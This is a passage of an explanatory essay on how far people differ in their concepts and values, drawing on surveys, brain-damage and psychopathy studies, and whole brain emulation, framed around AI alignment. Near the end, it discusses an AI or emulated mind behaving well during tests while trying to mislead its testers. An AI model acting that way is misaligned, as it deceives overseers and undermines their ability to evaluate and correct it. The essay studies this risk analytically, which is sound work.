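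People sometimes draw a concept's boundary differently. Duan and Lupyan describe earlier research on a US government survey that asked people whether they had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. Follow-up questions showed that about half of the respondents had counted only puffs they inhaled, and the other half every puff. Twenty-three percent had counted only cigarettes they finished, while 54 percent had counted a cigarette after a single puff. They also disagreed about whether clove cigarettes or marijuana counted. Across the 37 concepts in that research, only 51 percent of respondents had used the most common interpretation.

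According to *Are Semantic Representations Stable?*, people differ systematically even in how large a share they think "most" requires, though they differ less over "more than half." An instruction to do what most of the owners would accept could therefore mean different things to two people who both intended to obey it.

Most of this research studied English speakers in the United States, and comparisons between languages find further variation. *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis, Cahill and colleagues, 2023) finds that languages are more alike in how they relate word meanings within a subject than in how they relate one subject to another. For example, a language might organize its words for family members much as English does but connect family to property or religion quite differently.

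### Whether abstract words are worse

People might agree more about "penguin" than about "justice," because they can point at a penguin. Wang and Bi (2021), in *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, tested this by comparing how 20 adults rated the relationships among 90 words and the patterns of brain activity each word produced. On both measures, people differed more about abstract words than concrete ones. Agreement about concrete words wasn't especially high either. Lupyan, Piantadosi and colleagues, in *How Much Do We Agree on What Words Mean?*, report that when two people sort concrete words by similarity, the correlation between their results rarely exceeds 0.5.

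In *Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness* (October 2026), Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues reported the opposite result for brain activity. They scanned 111 participants in three experiments covering 806 nouns in all. In each experiment, abstract nouns produced more similar activity across people than concrete nouns did. In the default mode network, a set of regions involved in memory and reflection, the correlations between how concrete a noun was and how similarly people's brains responded to it were −0.65, −0.46 and −0.38. They suggest that abstract words depend heavily on social and emotional experience, which might be as widely shared as the experience of seeing a chair.

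These three experiments are much larger than Wang and Bi's, so the claim about brain activity now looks doubtful. But the people in the scanner were only rating how familiar each noun was. Two people could respond to "justice" with activity in the same regions and still disagree about what justice requires. The new study also doesn't address Wang and Bi's ratings, which are more relevant when one person gives another an instruction.

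However, a 2025 brain study by Visconti di Oleggio Castello and colleagues, described in *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz and Buehler, 2026), found patterns specific to each individual. Such a pattern explained over 30 percent of the variance in that person's own responses but less than 2 percent in anyone else's. Social concepts accounted for a disproportionate share of the differences, which fits poorly with the idea that social experience makes people's abstract concepts more alike.

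Durstewitz and Buehler asked 125 people to write short definitions of concepts. To measure how far apart two people's definitions were, they used a language model to turn each definition into a point in a mathematical space where similar sentences lie close together. They also tested whether a person's definitions could predict how that person would classify things. The predictions were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best possible score was about 89 percent, because people aren't perfectly consistent with themselves.

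So the definitions provided about a third of the possible improvement over guessing. The method may explain some of the shortfall, since a few sentences can't include everything a person knows about a concept. But the result suggests that asking people what they mean by a word is a limited way to find out how they will use it. The owners of a company could write down what "accept" means to them and still be surprised by their own reactions later.

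### What people value

Differences in people's values are harder to measure, partly because people express their values in the same ambiguous words. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) examines how 1,500 people in 75 countries answered a survey question about how an AI should behave. Respondents wrote two to five sentences in their own words, and the researchers recorded which values each answer mentioned.

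Truthfulness was the most common value, mentioned by 49 percent of respondents, followed by friendly helpfulness at 23 percent. These low percentages mostly reflect what people think to mention about AI in answers that averaged 40 words. Respondents who didn't mention truthfulness may still object to an AI lying to them. Similarly, nobody asked for forgiveness or meaning in life, though plenty of respondents must care about both.

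Direct disagreements are better evidence of different values. Among the 15 percent who mentioned whether an AI should act like a human, 57 percent wanted it to and 33 percent didn't. One person wanted to feel they were talking to a real person, while another found the idea "very creepy." Among the 11 percent who mentioned restrictions on what an AI will say or do, 65 percent favored them, 23 percent opposed them, and the rest were undecided or mixed. Some opponents saw the restrictions as censorship. People were nearly unanimous on other subjects. Of the 282 who mentioned an AI trying to influence its users' opinions, 265 were against it.

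Respondents who wanted truthfulness also disagreed somewhat about what it meant. Some wanted facts supported by expert consensus, others wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and a few wanted unpopular truths without any political correctness. An AI could satisfy all of them when asked about the boiling point of water, but it would have to choose between them when asked about vaccines. In one conversation that the researchers checked, a user who might well have asked for truthfulness in the survey asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct answers as propaganda.

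People also mean different things by "accessibility". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe an earlier project in which people in Nigeria, Germany and Japan broadly agreed that AI in education should be accessible. The Nigerian participants took this to mean high-quality answers, while the German and Japanese participants took it to mean adapting to the individual student.

Even the researchers had trouble agreeing on what respondents valued. Two people independently read a tenth of the answers, and their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the same answers, a language model agreed with the main human reader slightly more than the second person did, scoring 0.55.

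What respondents asked for varied somewhat by region. Respondents from Latin America were 13 percentage points less likely to ask for truthfulness. Those from German-speaking and neighboring countries were 21 points more likely to ask for caution, such as admitting uncertainty, which is the largest regional difference the researchers highlight. But even if half of respondents had come from that region, this gap would account for only about 8 percent of the variation in who asked for caution. Men and women differed by 12.5 points in how often they asked for friendliness. The researchers looked for patterns without prior hypotheses, so some of these differences may not replicate.

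The sample is also less global than its 75 countries suggest, because all the respondents were English-speaking online workers, many of them in the United States and Britain, and few were in Africa, South America or Asia. But much larger surveys of general values support the same conclusion. In 2011 the psychologists Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz compared value priorities across dozens of countries and found that, for most values, nationality accounted for only a small part of the differences between people. If you had to give a stranger unlimited power, choosing someone from your own country would therefore narrow the gap in most values only a little.

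These surveys measure what people say they want in ordinary circumstances, so they don't show whether people's values would diverge further if someone pursued those values without limit. Two neighbors might both rank honesty above kindness but have very different ideas of a perfect world.

### Why people get along anyway

People underestimate most of these differences. Lupyan and colleagues report that 44 percent of people said a seal is more like a whale than a penguin, and those people thought 75 percent of others would agree. Marti and colleagues found that, on most questions, people expected about two-thirds of others to agree with them, whether the true figure was near zero or as high as 80 percent. Their estimates rose only when actual agreement was higher than that.

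Lupyan and colleagues suggest three reasons why people seem able to communicate despite these differences. The differences might rarely matter outside special situations. People might notice misunderstandings quickly and fix them, or work out what the speaker meant from context. Or serious misunderstandings might be more common than anyone realizes.

People can organize concepts differently without practical problems, though the differences may make communication slightly harder. Two zookeepers can work together even if one thinks of penguins mainly as birds and the other as things that live in the cold, because both know which enclosure to clean. When Duan and Lupyan had one person write three clues for a word and another guess it, pairs who organized their concepts similarly did slightly better. The effect only just reached statistical significance, and the guessers couldn't ask questions.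 In a normal conversation, someone who got "Nile, reptile, river" and pictured a snake could say so.

The smoking survey fits the third explanation. An interviewer who asks whether you've smoked 100 cigarettes records a clear yes or no, and can't tell from it that you left out the ones you didn't finish. If this leads a doctor to give you bad advice, you can go back and explain. Most human cooperation gives people similar chances to correct misunderstandings. To use them, people need to agree on enough to notice when something has gone wrong, and the person who made the mistake has to be willing to listen.

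## What brain damage and rare genetic conditions change

People can usually clear up misunderstandings, partly because their brains work in much the same way. Occasionally an injury or a rare gene changes one part of a person's mental architecture and leaves the rest intact. Making such a change on purpose would be unethical, so researchers treat these cases as natural experiments and study what happened to the person's concepts and values. One reader in the LessWrong thread expected serious misalignment between people only in cases like these. If that is right, people with the most unusual brains should tend to have the strangest values. Most people with unusual brains are no danger to anyone, though, and the size of the difference in their brains doesn't explain why a few are.

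### Color without sight

The philosopher John Locke argued that no amount of explanation would let a person born blind understand color. Such a person might learn to say that marigolds are yellow while thinking that "yellow" means the feel of the petals.

*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) tested what blind people know about how animals look. Twenty adults who were blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by color. The researchers calculated how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile. The correlation between the two groups was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for color.

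These figures compare group averages, which hide differences between individuals. Comparing each person with the sighted group gives a better idea of how far apart two people are. On average, a sighted person's shape piles correlated at 0.60 with the sighted group's, and a blind person's at 0.46, a gap small enough to be due to chance. For color, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.12, and no blind participant sorted colors the way sighted people did.

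Another test did find a difference in how blind and sighted people judged shape. Participants got the names of three animals and picked the one whose shape differed most from the others. Sighted participants matched the most common answer from a separate group of 35 sighted people 74 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for blind participants. Given a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

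The result for color is surprising because color is the easiest of these features to describe. Sighted participants mostly agreed on short labels for their color piles, such as "white" or "gray", but their descriptions of the shape piles were long and inconsistent. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering what others tell them, they should have done best on color. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that robins are birds can work out that they have wings and feathers. This kind of inference fails for color because animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

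It also produces recognizable mistakes. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. But 55 percent correctly said that sharks have scales, which are too fine to see easily, while 75 percent of the sighted participants said that sharks have skin.

Blind people also know a good deal about color in general. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to know the color of a particular thing, such as a banana. But they agreed with sighted people that two bananas are more likely to match in color than two cars, and they made the same kind of judgment about objects they had never heard of.

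People can know what color things are and still make little use of color in categorizing them. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants could accurately name the colors of fruits and vegetables but didn't use color when asked to sort them.

The brain seems to develop many of the same specializations without sight. According to *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, people born blind have brain areas specialized for living things, as sighted people do. Blind and sighted people's judgments still differ in the details, more about how similar a crow is to a dove than about how similar a swamp is to a bay.

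So a concept can survive largely intact without the experience that seems to be its basis, though with gaps where language and inference don't help. These experiments didn't measure values. But blind people lack an entire sense, and few of their conceptual differences would matter to someone giving them instructions. If you asked a blind friend to choose paint for your kitchen, you would probably tell them which color you wanted, and they would understand why the color mattered to you.

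### Life without pain or fear

The LessWrong reader also mentioned a person who, because of a genetic quirk, doesn't suffer. This was probably Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes her without naming her. At 66 she had a hand operation that normally causes a lot of pain afterward. She took nothing stronger than paracetamol and rated her pain at zero out of ten until she went home the next day. She had often burned herself without noticing until she smelled her own flesh. When she ate Scotch bonnet peppers, she felt only a brief "pleasant glow."

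She has a common variant of a gene called FAAH and is missing a stretch of about 8,000 letters of DNA near that gene. FAAH makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a molecule that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained about 70 percent more anandamide than the average of four other people. Her son has the missing stretch but not the variant, and he reports a milder insensitivity to pain. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) reports that cutting the same stretch out of one copy of the chromosome in human cells reduced the output of FAAH by about half.

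The change affects more than pain. Cameron scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and she said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. She also often forgets words in the middle of a sentence. A deletion of 8,000 DNA letters, in a genome of about three billion, combined with a common variant to remove most of her pain and anxiety, two drives that nearly everyone is born with.

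Her values don't seem to have changed as much. Habib and colleagues describe a talkative, optimistic woman who lives with her husband and has two children. They mention no lack of concern for others, though they were looking for the cause of her painlessness and didn't test what she values. She understands "pain" well enough to use a pain scale, and rated hers one out of ten after a hip replacement. A harder test would be to ask her how much of a hospital's budget should go to relieving pain, since the answer depends on how bad pain is. She might judge this as well as anyone, because she has spent her life among people who feel pain and can tell her about it.

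Fear can also disappear while other motives remain. A woman known as S.M. has a rare genetic disease that destroyed both her amygdalae, structures deep in the brain that help people respond to threats. She shows almost no fear of snakes or horror films, and she has been slow to avoid people who might hurt her. Her lack of fear has mostly endangered herself. But she panicked when researchers had her breathe air high in carbon dioxide, so her brain can still produce something like terror.

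### Prefrontal damage in adults

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is a region low in the front of the brain, near the midline. People who damage it as adults usually keep their intelligence and their knowledge of social rules, but they lose much of their capacity for compassion, shame and guilt.

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied six such patients in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143. Based on interviews and reports from their families, a psychologist rated five of them as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and the sixth as mildly to moderately impaired. The researchers compared the six patients with 12 people with damage to other parts of the brain and 12 healthy people.

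All participants read 50 short scenarios and said whether they would take a certain action in each. Some scenarios had nothing to do with morality. Others were "impersonal" moral dilemmas, such as turning a runaway boxcar away from five people and toward one. In the "personal" dilemmas, the participant would hurt someone directly, for example by pushing a man off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

The patients answered the non-moral and impersonal scenarios much like everyone else. They also agreed with the other groups on eight of the 21 personal dilemmas, ones on which healthy people hardly ever disagree with each other. For example, none of the patients would abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. They differed on the other 13, such as whether to smother a baby to save a group of people. The odds that a patient would approve of the proposed act in these 13 dilemmas were about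 five times those for the other two groups.

Koenigs and colleagues think that the patients were relying on explicit rules. If you know that hurting people is wrong and that saving more lives is better, you don't need to feel anything to see that abandoning the baby is wrong. But the two rules conflict when smothering one baby would save several people. Most people feel strongly against doing it, and that feeling has a large effect on their decision. Patients without that feeling may decide based on the number of lives saved.

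Six patients are too few to measure the size of this effect precisely. But a larger share of patients approved in each of the 13 difficult dilemmas, and *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists nine other studies that found a similar tendency in people with damage to this region, frontal head injuries or a dementia that affects the frontal lobes. The cause is less certain. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, who later gave many of the same dilemmas to psychopaths, ask why someone who feels less guilt or embarrassment should judge only these dilemmas differently. They suggest that emotion might affect how bad a harm seems without determining whether it's judged wrong.

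The owners of a company run by an obedient AI would worry about a similar pattern. The patients and the healthy participants could have discussed dozens of ordinary moral questions without noticing a difference. They disagreed only when two considerations that usually favor the same choice favored different ones. However, healthy people disagreed among themselves about these 13 dilemmas, and some philosophers would side with the patients, so calling this value misalignment would be an exaggeration.

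*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage also tend to judge an action by its outcome and overlook the intention behind it. They may see little wrong with an attempted poisoning that failed. This change seems more serious because most of us use intentions to decide whom to trust, and we do that far more often than we face a decision about whether to smother someone.

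Damage elsewhere can push moral judgments in the opposite direction. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, tested people with damage to the hippocampus, a region best known for its role in memory, on both sides of the brain. These patients were less willing than healthy people to harm one person to save many, and their skin responses showed that the dilemmas upset them more. You couldn't predict which way someone's moral judgments would lean from knowing only that they had lost some brain tissue.

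### The same region damaged in infancy

Adults with this kind of damage often ruin their own lives through bad decisions, but Greene and Haidt (2002) write that these patients are more likely to hurt themselves than other people. Greene and Haidt contrast them with two people who suffered prefrontal damage very early in life. One was 15 months old when a vehicle ran over her, and the other was three months old when surgeons removed a tumor.

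Both seemed to recover well but grew up to lie and steal. They neglected their children and were at times physically aggressive, without apparent remorse. Their intelligence was roughly normal. But unlike people injured as adults, they didn't know social and moral rules well even in the abstract. When they reasoned about moral dilemmas as young adults, they mostly thought about how to avoid punishment, which is typical of 10-year-olds.

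Upbringing doesn't seem to explain the patients' behavior. They came from stable homes, with educated parents who spent a great deal of time trying to help them, and their siblings behaved normally. One plausible explanation is that children need this part of the brain to learn from reward and punishment, including the many small ones that teach them how to treat other people. Someone injured at 40 has already learned those lessons and practiced them for decades, so they can still state the rules, even if the feelings behind those rules have faded.

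If that's right, losing a part matters much more when it happens before learning begins. Two cases can't establish this, though. The woman had damage on both sides of her brain, while the man's was only on the right and extended beyond the ventromedial region. Neurologists are also more likely to see the children who turn out badly. Someone who had the same injury as a baby but grew up to be considerate would have little reason to visit a clinic and might never appear in the research.

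Still, these two people had plenty of good examples and explanations, and had the same parents as their siblings, who did learn. Exposure to human values wasn't enough for these two, so the fact that a blind person can learn about color from other people doesn't guarantee that values can be learned the same way.

### Whether psychopaths know right from wrong

Psychopathy is a pattern of traits that includes shallow emotions, lack of remorse, impulsiveness and a history of antisocial behavior. Clinicians usually diagnose it by scoring a checklist from interviews and official records. Psychopaths are relevant to this comparison because they may understand morality much as other people do but have very different motives.

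Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, argued for this view. They gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders at a Dutch forensic hospital, and to 35 healthy men. The dilemmas came from the same set that Koenigs and colleagues had used. All three groups were more willing to harm someone by flipping a switch than with their own hands. The groups did not differ significantly in their responses to the dilemmas or on a questionnaire about things like keeping promises and not stealing. During a stressful test, the stress hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not in the psychopaths, which fits with their having weaker emotional responses.

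The title is stronger than the evidence. The study included only 14 psychopaths, so it could easily have missed a real difference. In eight of the 11 dilemmas where harming one person would help others, the psychopaths were on average more willing to cause the harm than the healthy men and the other offenders, and in four of them the gap was 20 to 40 percentage points. These gaps weren't statistically significant, but they don't do much to suggest that the groups are the same.

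Earlier work had suggested that psychopaths fail to distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Most people think that wearing pajamas to a restaurant is wrong only because of a custom, while hitting the waiter would be wrong even if the restaurant allowed it. Adult psychopaths tended to judge both kinds of act as equally forbidden. They may have called everything wrong because they wanted to look good.

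*Psychopaths and blame* discusses a later study by Aharoni and colleagues that made this strategy useless by telling participants that exactly half of the acts belonged in each category. People with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse, but people who scored higher on the emotional part of the checklist did. Intelligence explained 54 percent of the variation in answers. A clever person can work out which acts are moral wrongs from how other people talk about them. This is much like inferring that a robin has wings because it is a bird, and it may likewise fail where other people's talk is no help.

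Later findings haven't settled the matter. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) noted that recent studies hadn't found psychopaths to be consistently worse at judging actions as right or wrong. The Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)*, an article on a brain-imaging study of about 250 incarcerated men, describes the evidence as mixed. Psychopaths often do as well as others at simple tasks, such as labeling "theft" as wrong and "charity" as right.

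A 2024 review, *Beyond Trolleyology*, describes a direct test of the idea that people with psychopathic traits know what is wrong but don't care. The researchers recruited American online workers with different levels of these traits. Some said whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. If the traits only changed what people care about, they should affect only the personal answers. If they only made people misunderstand society's rules, they should affect both sets of answers equally. The results suggested that people with stronger psychopathic traits see society's standards somewhat differently and also hold different standards themselves. The participants were ordinary workers, so the result may not apply to violent offenders.

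According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, studies have also linked psychopathy to a willingness to sacrifice one person for many, but not to judging that the sacrifice is right. This makes the Dutch result more puzzling, because Cima and colleagues asked participants what they would do and still found no significant difference.

"Know but don't care" is therefore too simple, but psychopaths' grasp of right and wrong still seems much closer to normal than their behavior. According to *Neuroscientific and Genetic Evidence in Criminal Cases*, psychopathic offenders commit twice as many violent crimes as other offenders and are at least five times as likely to commit another violent crime. Part of this is circular, because the checklist counts criminal history. The comparison also covers only offenders, not people with psychopathic traits who have never been convicted. But a modest difference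 in understanding could hardly explain such a large difference in violence, which probably comes mostly from motives and self-control.

### Why the size of a brain difference is a poor guide

A larger difference in the brain doesn't always mean a larger difference in values. A large part of the human brain normally handles vision, and in people born blind it has never received a normal image, yet their values are not unusual. Psychopaths' values are, though they usually have no visible brain injury. Researchers have found differences in psychopaths' brain activity, such as a weaker amygdala response to moral dilemmas, but S.M. has no working amygdala and isn't known for cruelty.

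Children who lose the entire left half of the cerebral cortex, which normally handles most language, often grow up with language problems that seem milder than the social problems of the two people with early prefrontal injuries. The comparison is rough because the abilities are so different, but the smaller injuries apparently did more lasting harm. The effects depend on which part of the brain changed and whether other parts can take over its work.

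The human cases suggest that even if AI systems are built very differently from us, we can't infer that they differ from us in the concepts behind values. An AI might lack many things that a human brain has and still get values roughly right, if what it lacks is only the equivalent of sight. It might also resemble us in nearly every way that anyone has measured but lack whatever makes other people's pain matter to it.

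A good objection to using human cases this way is that they cover only a narrow range of minds. Height is a poor guide to which professional basketball players score the most, because nearly all of them are tall, but it still matters in basketball. Similarly, everyone with an unusual brain is still inside the tiny human dot on Yudkowsky's map of possible minds. The size of a difference might predict a great deal across the whole map even if it predicts little within that dot.

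The people in these studies also had other human capacities and other people to help them learn. A blind woman learns about color with a brain that is otherwise much like other people's, from people who love her and correct her mistakes. Jo Cameron has felt little pain, but she may still hate to see her children upset. An AI that lacked one human drive would probably lack most of the others too, and it would have to learn from human writing and feedback what people get partly from those drives. The two people injured as infants had good teachers and nearly all other human capacities, but they still didn't learn to care about others in the usual way. An AI could end up more like them or more like a blind person who understands color, depending on what a mind needs in order to learn values from examples.

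## Whether an uploaded person would keep human concepts and values

Uploading would keep a person's mind architecture but replace their neurons, their body and most of their circumstances. This is roughly the reverse of a brain injury, which changes part of the architecture but leaves the person in a human body, living a human life. Nobody has uploaded a person, so the evidence consists of thought experiments and some work on worms and flies. The case is still useful because an upload would have a human architecture on a foreign substrate (the physical material a mind runs on), which separates two differences that AI systems combine. A language model runs on computer chips and also has a foreign architecture, and what it has in common with us is the human writing it learned from.

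### How to copy a brain

Researchers call uploading whole brain emulation. Technicians would preserve a dead person's brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick, and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software would trace the neurons from slice to slice to produce a wiring diagram, called a connectome. Researchers would then estimate how each neuron and connection behaves, and a computer would use the estimates to calculate the brain's activity from moment to moment. The researchers would connect this model to a simulated or robotic body that supplies sights, sounds and hormones and turns the model's signals into movement and speech.

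Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, argue that nobody would need to understand how the brain produces thoughts. Knowing the parts and the rules by which they affect each other could be enough. They distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which only imitates a system's outward behavior. Suppose a brain in state x receives input I and moves to its next state by a rule f:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

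A simulation has to give nearly the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs. An emulation must also follow the same rule for how its states change, once you translate the brain's states into the model's.

Brains are probably chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow, so no copy could match the original exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise. The upload would then differ from the original person only as much as she might have differed from herself if the noise had been different.

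How much detail a brain emulation needs depends on whether small-scale events in the brain affect the larger scale only in ways that a simpler model can capture. This is true of computers, which can be emulated without simulating their electronics, but not of turbulent water. Sandberg and Bostrom list 11 levels of detail, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most experts chose levels 4 to 6. Level 4 includes the firing of individual neurons, level 5 adds electrical and chemical properties of their membranes, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other molecules. Two participants thought less detail might be enough, and two thought early emulations might need to include the states or arrangement of protein complexes.

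### What researchers have emulated so far

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found meaningful progress in brain emulation only in small animals. In 1986, biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Models now reproduce some of the worm's behaviors. But Davy Deng, who is trying to build digital brains of small animals, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that attempts to emulate the worm's brain activity have failed. Deng concludes that wiring alone isn't enough. By 2025, the largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail was about a cubic millimeter, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research center, thinks a human emulation is probably a few decades away.

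In March 2026 the company Eon Systems presented a virtual fruit fly that walked to food, stopped to clean its antennae, and ate. Its report *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a brain model of about 140,000 simplified neurons, wired like a real fly's. But the model sent the body only a few signals, such as "turn" and "go forward," and separate software trained to imitate real flies moved the legs. The team set by hand how strongly some signals affected the body. The simulation largely left out hunger, hormones and learning.

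Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed how little such a performance can prove. They connected a model of the worm's wiring to a virtual fly body. They linked signals from the fly's joints at random to the worm's sensory neurons, and trained a network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The virtual fly walked very much like a real one, although worms have no legs. They say that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm brain, because all the learning happened in the trained network. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found similar problems in a wave of online demonstrations in which fly brains seemed to play video games, and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies."

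The same trick would be harder to detect with a person. A company could scan a woman's brain badly and train a language model to turn the upload's activity into speech that sounds like hers. Her family might recognize her jokes even if everything they recognized came from the language model. Ordinary conversation with the upload would therefore be weak evidence that her values had survived.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

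Eric Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, doubts that copying someone's connectome, the map of connections between their neurons, would copy their psychology. A connectome omits hormones and neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that can switch whole circuits on or off and change how a neuron fires. Antidepressants and tranquilizers can change a person's mood without rewiring the brain, so two brains with the same wiring could want quite different things. Jo Cameron's connectome might not show the cause of her painlessness, which seems to be the amount of one chemical.

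This is a strong argument against copying only the wiring, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that most brain models still leave out neuromodulation. It is weaker against the original proposal, because levels 5 and 6 on Sandberg and Bostrom's list already include the state of modulation and neurotransmitter concentrations. Mandelbaum replies that the finer the necessary detail, the further away uploading is. That may be right, but it concerns when uploading will be possible, not whether a sufficiently detailed upload would keep its values.

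Mandelbaum's other argument could apply even to a very detailed copy. Some philosophers think conscious experience depends on the brain's particular biology, so a computer couldn't have it. Mandelbaum doesn't claim they are right, but if they are, an upload would feel nothing. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so the upload might have no desires. On many theories, a mind without desires can't have beliefs either. Uploads might then be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to motivate.

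This conclusion seems too strong for a true emulation. If the model follows the same rule as the brain, it will send the signal to reach for a glass of water whenever the brain would have. If the upload didn't reach for the glass when the brain would have, the copy would be physically inaccurate. An upload that reached for it without feeling thirsty might not "want" water in Mandelbaum's sense, which would matter a great deal for its welfare, but people could still predict its behavior by treating it as thirsty.

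### Whether the hardware would leak

Hardware could change an upload's reflective concepts, as the LessWrong reader suggested, only if some fact about the machine affected what the upload thinks or feels, and most facts about it wouldn't. An uploaded person wouldn't feel the processor getting warm, just as you can't feel the sodium channels in your neurons.

The hardware is more likely to affect her concepts through the speed of the simulation. Sandberg and Bostrom count an emulation as successful even if it runs faster or slower than the original. She couldn't detect a slowdown if her virtual surroundings slowed down with her, but she could on a call with someone outside. Suppose the software saves computing power by doing calculations only for active neurons. If hard thinking activates more neurons, the simulation might slow down whenever she concentrates, and her friend on the call would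 seem to talk faster. After a few months, part of what she means by "a hard problem" might be one that makes everyone else seem to speed up. Her reflective concept of difficulty would then include a fact about the hardware, as the reader suggested.

This leak seems harmless, because she would notice it and could explain it to people. Someone who moves to the mountains also gets a different idea of a tiring walk. A leak she couldn't notice might be worse. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a human brain would take one to three petabytes of memory, and memory is now one of the main bottlenecks. Suppose engineers saved memory by simplifying how connections between neurons change with experience. She might then find it harder to forgive someone, or to stop trusting someone who had cheated her, and think this was just her opinion of them.

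### "Tired," "effort" and "death"

An accurately copied person would at first have the same concepts as before, because the copy would include whatever stores them. Some of those concepts might then change much faster than others.

Her concept of "tired" might not change at all. Sleepiness depends on chemistry in the brain and body, so if the emulation included that chemistry, she would get sleepy after about sixteen hours of her own time. If engineers left it out, she might immediately stop feeling tired, but that would be an error in the copy. She would still understand the word, much as Cameron understands "pain," though she might forget that her colleagues need rest.

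Her concept of effort would probably change only with experience. Long division would feel as hard as ever, because she would still have a human working memory. The reader's suggestion that an AI might think about power consumption where we think about willpower wouldn't apply to her at first, since she wouldn't feel the power being used. But if she had to pay for her own computing, or could divide a job among ten copies of herself, she would learn to consider new factors. Eventually, when she said something wasn't worth the effort, she might mostly mean that the electricity would cost too much.

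An uploaded person would immediately have trouble applying the concept of death. For us, the body stops, experience ends, and memories are permanently lost at about the same time, so we seldom have to ask which of these death is. An upload could be paused for a year and then continue in the middle of a sentence. Someone could also delete a copy of her that had been running for an afternoon, while another copy carried on with all her memories except the last few hours. She would have to decide whether the deleted copy had died, and her old concept of death might not settle it, just as the concept of marriage didn't settle the case of the copied husband. People already disagree about such questions. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist at the McGovern Institute, says that if she existed only as thoughts on a computer, she wouldn't be alive in a meaningful sense.

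An upload's concepts might change more because of its situation than because of its substrate. For example, "death" is hard to apply to an upload because an upload can be paused and duplicated. The concept would be just as hard to apply to biological people if doctors could pause and duplicate living bodies.

### Errors, new circumstances and enhancement

An upload's values could change because of errors in the copy, because of its new circumstances, or because someone deliberately altered its mind. Copying errors are the most similar to brain damage, and their location would matter at least as much as their number. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that behaves like a typical human from one that behaves like a particular individual. If an upload lost all memory of her children but was otherwise a typical human, it would be awful for her and her family, but she might be no more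 dangerous to everyone else than any other stranger. She would pose a greater risk to other people if she kept every memory but lost her capacity for guilt, though her family might be slower to notice that change.

New circumstances could change the values of even a perfect copy of a person. If an upload ran a hundred times faster than a living brain, a weekly call with her sister would come about once every two years of her own time. She would probably grow less close to her sister and care less about what people outside thought of her. If someone copied her, both copies would remember buying the same house and would have to work out who owned it. These are human reactions to situations no human has faced, so we have little idea how they would turn out.

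In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, gave an example about deliberately enhancing an emulated person. Suppose you get to know the person really well before giving him a high-stakes job. Carlsmith says you shouldn't also give him a strange new intelligence drug as he starts, because it would alter his psychology and you would have tested a different mind from the one doing the job. He thinks AI developers should likewise avoid increasing a system's abilities while giving it dangerous new options. He thinks it is importantly safer for a system to face new situations with a mind that people have tested than with a changed one.

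This seems right as a rule, but it can be hard to distinguish a new situation from a changed mind. If the emulated man ran at a hundred times normal speed, he would have a century of new experience by the end of his first year. Even if nobody had drugged him, his mind by then would be one that nobody had tested. He would also have a reason to behave well during the tests, and Carlsmith acknowledges that testing an AI becomes much less informative if it is trying to mislead the testers. Engineers could partly get around this by restarting the man from the same saved state and putting him through hundreds of different situations, each of which he would think was the first. No employer can do that with an ordinary applicant, and many people would consider it cruel.

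### From an exact copy to a language model

Uploads are at one end of a range of possible minds, followed by damaged copies, then AI modeled on the brain, with today's language models at the other end.

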